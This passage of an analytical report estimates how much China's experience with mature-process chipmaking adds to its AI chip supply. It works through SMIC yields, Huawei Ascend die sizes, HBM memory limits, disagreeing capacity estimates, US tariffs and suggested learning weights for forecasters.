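| GlobalFoundries | Large | 14nm in volume | Rich owner, but wanted a return | Samsung licence, IBM engineers, EUV | Stopped in 2018 |
| Intel at 10nm | Large | World leader at 14nm | Ample | Full access to tools; its own experts | About three years late |
| SMIC | Moderate at first, now large | Yes, with some steps skipped | Heavy state support | Former TSMC staff, DUV tools, no EUV | 7nm-class and N+3 |
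| Rapidus | None | None | Mostly state | IBM design, EUV | No volume production yet |

These cases show that large-scale production on mature processes isn't enough to take a company to the frontier, since UMC and GlobalFoundries had it and stopped advancing. Including companies that never aimed for the frontier, such as Hua Hong, would add more counterexamples.

It is harder to tell whether a firm needs large-scale production on older processes before it can reach the frontier. Every firm that now makes advanced logic chips in volume made older ones first, but any firm that has been in the business long enough would have done so, whether or not it needed the experience. In memory, Samsung entered the DRAM market at the 64K generation without having made earlier DRAMs, so a newcomer doesn't always have to repeat every step. Rapidus may show whether the same is possible in logic.

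Large-scale production on older processes could still help, but seven cases aren't enough to measure how much, because the firms differ in too many ways at once and several of the advantages tend to occur together. TSMC and UMC are the closest comparison because they shared a country and an origin. The difference between them seems to be TSMC's steady progress through recent process generations. Recruited engineers and imported machines explain more of the timing of SMIC's progress than its production on older processes does.

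A modest business in older chips probably helps a latecomer. It trains engineers to run a factory, wins customers and, in China's case, may have made it easier to import machines. But these cases give no sign that the benefit keeps growing with every new 28nm factory. SMIC reached 7nm before most of China's new factories for older chips opened, and Rapidus still had to get its 2nm transistor from IBM, even though Japan has far more older capacity than the company needs.

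## How should forecasts of AI chip supply count experience in older processes?

A forecast of China's AI chip supply should start from what its advanced lines make now and add very little for experience on older ones. SMIC's current yields already reflect most of what it learned in its mature factories. Doubling China's cumulative output of mature chips would take about six years and would probably give SMIC less than 10% more good dies from each advanced wafer. Memory, machines and die size all affect supply more.

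### A simple supply model

An AI processor usually combines two kinds of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data. Supply then depends on three pieces of arithmetic:

processors from logic = advanced wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

AI processors = the smallest of (processors from logic, processors the HBM supply allows, processors the packaging lines can assemble)

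computing power = AI processors × performance per processor

Suppose a foundry allocates 10,000 wafers a month to a processor with two logic dies. If each wafer holds 143 dies and 23 percent of them work, the foundry can make enough dies for nearly 2 million processors a year. But if there is only enough HBM for 300,000 processors, only 300,000 can be built, and a higher yield would only add to the unused dies.

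Experience with older processes could give a new line a better starting yield, make that yield improve faster, or let a company open advanced lines sooner. All three increase the supply of logic dies, so they add little to AI chip supply while memory is scarcer.

### Huawei's smaller dies

Huawei's Ascend AI processors show how much chip design can change supply. The Ascend 910C, its best processor in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, its main processor for 2026, has two of about 400 mm² each. The research group Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's plans up to 2031, thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

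A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. The simple yield formula then gives:

| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Yield at 0.5 flaws per cm² | 4% | 14% |
| Good dies per wafer | 3 | 19 |
| Yield at 0.2 flaws per cm² | 26% | 45% |
| Good dies per wafer | 21 | 64 |

At 0.5 defects per cm², Huawei gets between six and seven times as many processors from a wafer, and at 0.2 it gets three times as many. But each new die has less circuitry, so the total area of working silicon is a fairer measure. That area rises about fourfold at 0.5 defects per cm² and by 82 percent at 0.2.

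SMIC is probably in this range. Goldman Sachs expects its yield on advanced wafers to be 23 percent in 2026, 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). A yield of 23 percent implies 0.37 flaws per cm² if the dies are 400 mm² and 0.22 if they are 665 mm². Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, which implies 0.26 flaws per cm². All three estimates are higher than the 0.14 rumoured in 2023 for SMIC's N+2 process, but N+3 is newer.

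Die size may also reconcile two TechInsights assessments of making AI chips on N+3. TechInsights expressed doubts in March 2026, but in May its *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies with advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. At 0.26 flaws per cm², the yield is 12 percent for an 800 mm² die and 35 percent for a 400 mm² die.

The formula is only a rough guide to AI chips. Designers can switch off a faulty section of a large die and sell the rest, which raises the usable yield. Using smaller dies also gives the package more chances to fail, because a processor needs more of them for the same amount of circuitry and they have to be joined together.

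### What a head start is worth

Experience in older processes can be compared with these design gains by expressing both as extra working silicon. In the earlier illustration, a practised but isolated foundry that doubled its output on older processes cut its costs by 8 percent, or by 2 percent if experience counts for less the more distant the process. If the whole saving came from better yields, the foundry would get about 9 percent more good dies from the same number of wafers in the first case, and about 2 percent more in the second.

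Making more wafers would add far more to chip supply. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative.

| Change | Extra working silicon | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
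| Cutting dies from 665 to 400 mm², at 0.5 flaws per cm² | about 300% | One redesign |
| The same change at 0.2 flaws per cm² | 82% | One redesign |
| Raising yield from 23 to 50 percent, as Goldman expects | 117% | Four years |
| Expanding from 45,000 to 80,000 wafers a month | 78% | About two years |
| Doubling older output, each old wafer counting as 0.18 of a new one | 9% | About six years |
| Doubling older output, each old wafer counting as 0.03 | 2% | About six years |

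Goldman's forecast of yield rising from 23 to 50 percent in four years implies about 21 percent more good dies per wafer each year. At that pace, a 9 percent gain equals about five months of progress and a 2 percent gain about five weeks.

A company just starting on 7nm could gain more. In the same illustration, an isolated beginner saved 21 percent, which would mean 27 percent more good dies, or a little over a year of progress at SMIC's pace. But a beginner makes few wafers, so even a large percentage gain adds little to national supply, and much of the gain disappears by the time the company is producing in volume.

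Forecasters can easily count SMIC's experience twice by starting from the 23 percent yield and then adding a bonus for the company's long history. The yield already reflects that history, so only experience from mature wafers that SMIC has yet to make can justify a bonus.

### Eight months to make a chip

Experience in older processes might also help yields improve faster. SMIC's engineers get plenty of practice at tracing faults, but slow production limits how often they can learn from a finished chip. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

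An engineer who has to see the finished processor before trying the next fix can therefore complete three rounds in two years at SMIC and eight at TSMC. The real difference is smaller, because engineers can check many steps earlier using test structures, and some of SMIC's eight months is packaging. Still, cutting SMIC's cycle to five months would probably help its engineers more than another 28nm factory would.

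The delay also directly reduces output while production is growing. Goldman expects China's supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46 percent a year. At that rate, a five-month delay leaves about 15 percent fewer finished chips at any given time, which is more than the 9 percent that doubling output from older processes might add.

Good factory management could shorten the cycle, and a company can learn it on mature lines. But SMIC has had many years to learn it, so most of the remaining delay probably has other causes, such as the extra steps of multiple patterning or a shortage of particular machines.

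### Opening new lines

Experience in older processes might help most with opening new lines. A company that already runs cleanrooms has buildings, suppliers and trained staff, so it may be able to start an advanced line months before a newcomer. If every line opened three months early, capacity at any given time would be about 7 percent higher at the growth rate Patel and colleagues expect, or 22 percent higher if capacity grew fivefold in two years.

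The Chinese government aims to increase advanced chip output fivefold. According to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (February 2026), Hua Hong, which used to concentrate on mature chips, has joined the effort at the request of central and local governments, with some technical help from Huawei. At SMIC, Liang Mong-song has been advising on how to copy the Shanghai factory's advanced process at plants in Beijing.

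Both cases fit the idea that a country with many chip factories can open advanced lines more quickly. In both, the advanced process comes from people who already know it, whether at Huawei or at SMIC's Shanghai plant. Hua Hong contributes a workforce and the ability to run a factory, but it is unclear how much of its new capacity will be at 7nm. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* describes Hua Hong as expanding lines for 28nm and 22nm.

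Machines are a tighter limit than staff. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting machines, so some of that equipment might not form production lines in 2026. A line with extra etching machines but no lithography machine can't print chip patterns, and experienced staff can do little about that. Zhao didn't say which processes the equipment was for, though Tom's Hardware presumes it is for advanced ones.

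### Why the starting figures disagree

Estimates of China's current advanced capacity differ by far more than any plausible gain from learning.

| Source | What it counts | Starting figure, wafers a month | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips, and official targets | Under 20,000 | 100,000 in one to two years, and another 500,000 by 2030 |
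| UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware | Several "advanced" factories | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 | 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | China's supply at 7nm and below | About 10,000 in 2025 | 410,000 in 2035 |

Goldman's 2025 supply figure can be worked out from its forecast of 410,000 wafers in 2035. *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives the growth rate, and dividing the forecast by ten years of 46 percent growth gives a little over 9,000 wafers. Goldman's demand figures give a similar result. *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (顾, 2026) reports that Goldman expects Chinese demand to grow by 17 percent a year to 619,000 wafers in 2035, which implies demand of about 129,000 in 2025. Subtracting Goldman's 92 percent shortfall leaves a supply of roughly 10,000.

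Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Capacity is what a factory could process and output is what it does process, so a line waiting for machines may count toward capacity but not output. Tom's Hardware takes the UBS estimate to include 22nm and 28nm, in which case 7nm capacity is well below 30,000. UBS also refers to "capacity expansion", which could mean additions to existing capacity.

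Goldman may be counting only good chips, expressed as the number of full wafers they would fill. At a 23 percent yield, SemiAnalysis's 45,000 wafers would produce about 10,000 wafers' worth of good chips, which would reconcile the two estimates almost exactly. The forecast for 2035 fits this reading less well. At a 75 percent yield, 410,000 wafers' worth of good chips would require about 550,000 wafers of raw capacity. Goldman expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity a year until 2031 and 20,000 a year after that, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. Those additions total 260,000 to 380,000, so other foundries would have to provide well over 100,000.

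Under Goldman's figures, SMIC would add 150,000 to 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2030, less than half of China's official target of 600,000 in total. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC expressed doubt to Nikkei that Chinese chipmakers could expand very quickly while so many equipment restrictions remained.

Repeated forecasts can also look like independent ones. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026), a DIGITIMES article, gives an outlook of 66 percent self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035. That is Goldman's 410,000 divided by its 619,000, so the figure almost certainly comes from Goldman's forecast. Goldman's forecasts have also changed quickly. Its estimate of Chinese chip investment in 2030, $82 billion, is 79 percent higher than the one it made a year earlier.

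The starting figures differ by a factor of 4.5, so a forecaster would gain more from finding out which one is right than from refining the value of experience in older processes.

### Memory as the limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been the main limit on production of Huawei's best processors. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs from the available logic dies if it had enough memory.

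Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million processors, five times as many. The two agree closely about Chinese HBM, though. Epoch AI expects it to supply about 240,000 processors. The rest of the increase comes from other kinds of memory:

| Memory | Ascend processors in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
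| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei got around the HBM shortage by designing a version of the Ascend 950 that probably doesn't need HBM. This version fetches data more slowly, so Huawei intends it for the stage when an AI model reads a prompt, which needs less data traffic than writing the reply. Patel and colleagues had mentioned the kind of memory it uses but thought it unsuitable for the leading models. This one product decision added 750,000 processors to the forecast, though they are not the most useful kind.

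Another forecast looks much lower partly because it uses different units. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, says Huawei planned to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies already in stock. At two dies per processor, that is up to 800,000 processors.

#### Are wafers scarce as well?

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint than memory on China's AI chip designers.

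Both views seem reasonable given the supply model. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Making those at a 23 percent yield takes around 5,400 wafers a month, before packaging losses. This is only 12 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity on SemiAnalysis's figures, but over a quarter of China's output on Nikkei's. SMIC also makes phone processors on the same lines, and Patel and colleagues say these make better business sense because they are smaller. Governments help decide who gets the remaining wafers, and Huawei comes first, so a smaller designer could easily run out of wafers while Huawei is running out of HBM.

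If wafers are scarcer than Epoch AI assumes, better logic yields matter more, and so does any improvement in them from experience in older processes. But a 9 percent gain on 5,400 wafers a month is equivalent to fewer than 500 extra wafers a month. SMIC could get as many by switching a small part of its phone chip production to AI chips.

#### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor that first shipped in 2022.

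| Scenario | Huawei, millions of H100-equivalents | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 | 23 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 | Nearly 100 |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 | Nearly 100 |
| 2030, with very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 | Nearly 100 in 2028, probably more by 2030 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many processors as Huawei in 2026, and each has roughly seven times the computing power on paper, so Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's. Part of the difference per processor comes from transistor density. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin processors fits about 224 million. Epoch AI also points to die area, chip design, clock speed and power. Huawei makes fewer processors largely because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

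Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power. Adding other Chinese companies' output would bring China's total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. The United States also has suppliers other than Nvidia, including Google, which designs its own AI processors.

These comparisons use peak speeds and leave out software and networking. Nvidia's software is better, so the real gap may be wider, although Huawei partly compensates by linking thousands of processors. The gap is smaller for work that depends on fetching data quickly. In 2028, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would supply about 3 percent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia, compared with 1 percent as much arithmetic.

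Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. The quality and number of Huawei's logic dies should therefore matter more later in the decade. Even so, 9 percent more logic would raise the optimistic figure for 2030 only from 12–18 million to 13–20 million, and only if there were enough memory to go with it.

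Goldman sounds more hopeful about China and expects CXMT to be able to meet 40 percent of the country's HBM demand by 2028. Both that and Epoch AI's 1 percent figure can be true, because Goldman compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with the world's largest AI chip company.

### Older skills that do matter

A count of mature logic wafers would leave out some experience that could be quite useful. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, so CXMT has relevant experience from years of making ordinary DRAM, though it still has to learn how to drill connections through the dies and stack them. Patel and colleagues also credit CXMT's rapid progress to engineers hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and to American and Japanese toolmakers that taught it parts of the process.

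Packaging is another case. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms for decades, and Epoch AI regards the resulting experience as a real strength. Huawei plans to use this experience in a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another. Its target of "1.4nm" chips by 2031 refers to these stacked chips. Their transistors would still be 5nm-class, but two layers would fit about as many into the same area as a single layer made with a 1.4nm process.

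Huawei intends to practise on phone chips first and bring LogicFolding to Ascend in 2030. Stacks of small dies are much more likely to work. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect density, fewer than 2 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Testing dies before bonding them can avoid some of this waste, but large dies are also hotter and harder to align.

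A forecast should give DRAM and packaging their own learning curves. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds whole wafers together to make flash memory, which is closer to what LogicFolding requires than anything done on a 28nm logic line. Flash memory tolerates more defects and produces less heat than a processor, so this skill will carry over to LogicFolding only in part.

### Would tariffs on mature chips slow China's AI chips?

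The United States has already imposed an additional duty on Chinese semiconductors, but the rate is 0 percent until 23 June 2027. It will then rise to a level that the US Trade Representative (USTR) must announce at least 30 days beforehand. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) imposed the duty after an investigation under Section 301, the part of US trade law that covers unfair foreign practices. The duty is added to an existing 50 percent tariff. Steptoe's *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs* still lists the increase for June 2027.

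The government could change it before then. JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out that leaving the rate open gives the president something to trade in talks with China. A separate 25 percent tariff on certain semiconductors began in January 2026 under a different law.

Even if the new rate were high enough to stop Americans from importing Chinese chips altogether, SMIC would lose little revenue. About nine-tenths of its sales are to Chinese buyers, so all its foreign customers together bring in only about $290 million a quarter. If SMIC lost every one of them and saved nothing on costs, the state could easily cover the loss, which would be about 15 percent of what SMIC was spending on factories and machines each quarter in 2025.

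The tariff also covers only chips, related components and silicon, not finished goods such as a Chinese washing machine with Chinese chips inside. Extending it to finished goods would hurt China's makers of mature chips more. Hua Hong and smaller firms might then build fewer factories, leaving Chinese toolmakers fewer places to test and refine new machines. This is the most plausible way for a tariff on mature chips to slow China's progress in AI chips, but it would take years, and the effect could be weak because Beijing can order factories to keep buying Chinese tools.

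A tariff could even help advanced production slightly. If it left mature lines idle, SMIC could move some of their engineers and immersion machines to 7nm.

Controls on equipment would do much more to limit supply. A ban on selling immersion machines to SMIC, or on servicing those it owns, would directly limit the number of advanced wafers it could make, even if the machines were officially for making 28nm chips. It would also give Chinese toolmakers a more captive market, as earlier restrictions did, so the effect on supply would be strongest in the first few years.

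HBM controls have an even more direct effect while memory is the limit. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls and didn't ask for more lithography tools or access to TSMC. That fits with memory being the more urgent problem in 2025, though governments don't always ask for what they need most.

### Weights for a forecast

The evidence supports roughly these weights for experience on an advanced process. They are judgements based on studies that disagree, so the ranges matter as much as the central values.

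| Output | Weight per wafer | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own wafers on the same advanced process | 1 | – |
| The firm's own wafers on the process just before | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Another firm's wafers on the same process | 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 |
| The firm's own wafers at 28nm and larger | 0.01 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Another firm's wafers at 28nm and larger | 0 | 0 to 0.01 |

SMIC's N+3 process directly follows N+2, its 7nm process, so forecasts for N+3 should give 7nm phone chips considerable weight. They should weight another firm's wafers towards the top of the range when the two companies cooperate closely. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei's own factories to work with SMIC on improving yields, and engineers at both firms could learn from each other's 7nm wafers in ways they can't from Nexchip's display chips.

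The mature weight adds little. Zhao forecast that SMIC would increase its capacity by about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during 2026. If all the added capacity went to mature chips, a full year of production would be 480,000 wafers, which would count as 4,800 advanced wafers at a weight of 0.01. SMIC would make that many advanced wafers in about two days at SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 a month, or in about a week at Nikkei's 20,000. Even at a weight of 0.03, the mature wafers would count as at most about three weeks of advanced production.

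These weights apply only to learning. A forecaster should count the other benefits of mature factories in the parts of the supply model they affect. The estimate of possible advanced wafers should include immersion machines that could move to 7nm, with a probability attached. Profits matter only if the government or lenders wouldn't provide the same money. For toolmakers, a forecaster should count how many of their machines have passed trials on advanced lines, since China's total mature capacity is a poor guide to that number.

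Older factories could still surprise forecasters if they help make Chinese lithography machines reliable. The new state-owned lithography company, Aishengna, plans to make about 20 immersion machines in 2027. The earlier estimate was that 15 ASML machines could finish just under 30,000 7nm wafers a month. At that rate, 20 equally good machines could finish nearly 40,000, almost as much as SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The first Chinese machines will surely be slower and less accurate. But if they become reliable at 28nm and then pass trials at 7nm, forecasters should raise their estimates of advanced capacity for the late 2020s by much more than any learning weight would imply.

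Comparing Hua Hong with Dongguan Guangmao offers a fairly direct test of the learning weight. Guangmao, a Huawei-backed company founded in late 2023, is also trying to make chips more advanced than 10nm, but lacks Hua Hong's long history in mature chips. If Hua Hong's first 7nm yields are clearly better than Guangmao's after a similar number of wafers and with similar machines, a mature weight of 0.01 is probably too low for new entrants. If Guangmao does as well or better, help from Huawei matters more than years of experience at 28nm. Neither company is likely to publish its yields, so outsiders may have to judge from teardowns and from which company wins orders for large dies.

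Better estimates for foundries could also change the weights, especially if Goldberg and colleagues' equation weighted near and distant processes separately. If processes four steps back had a weight of 0.1, each year's mature output would count about as much as several months of SMIC's advanced production.

How much any weight on logic experience matters also depends on the supply of HBM. While HBM is short, an error in the weight given to mature processes will hardly change the forecast for Huawei's best processors. If CXMT expands faster than expected or the United States relaxes its HBM controls, Huawei will be able to use every good die that SMIC can make. Yields on large dies would then matter much more, though SMIC's own advanced wafers would still be the best guide to them.
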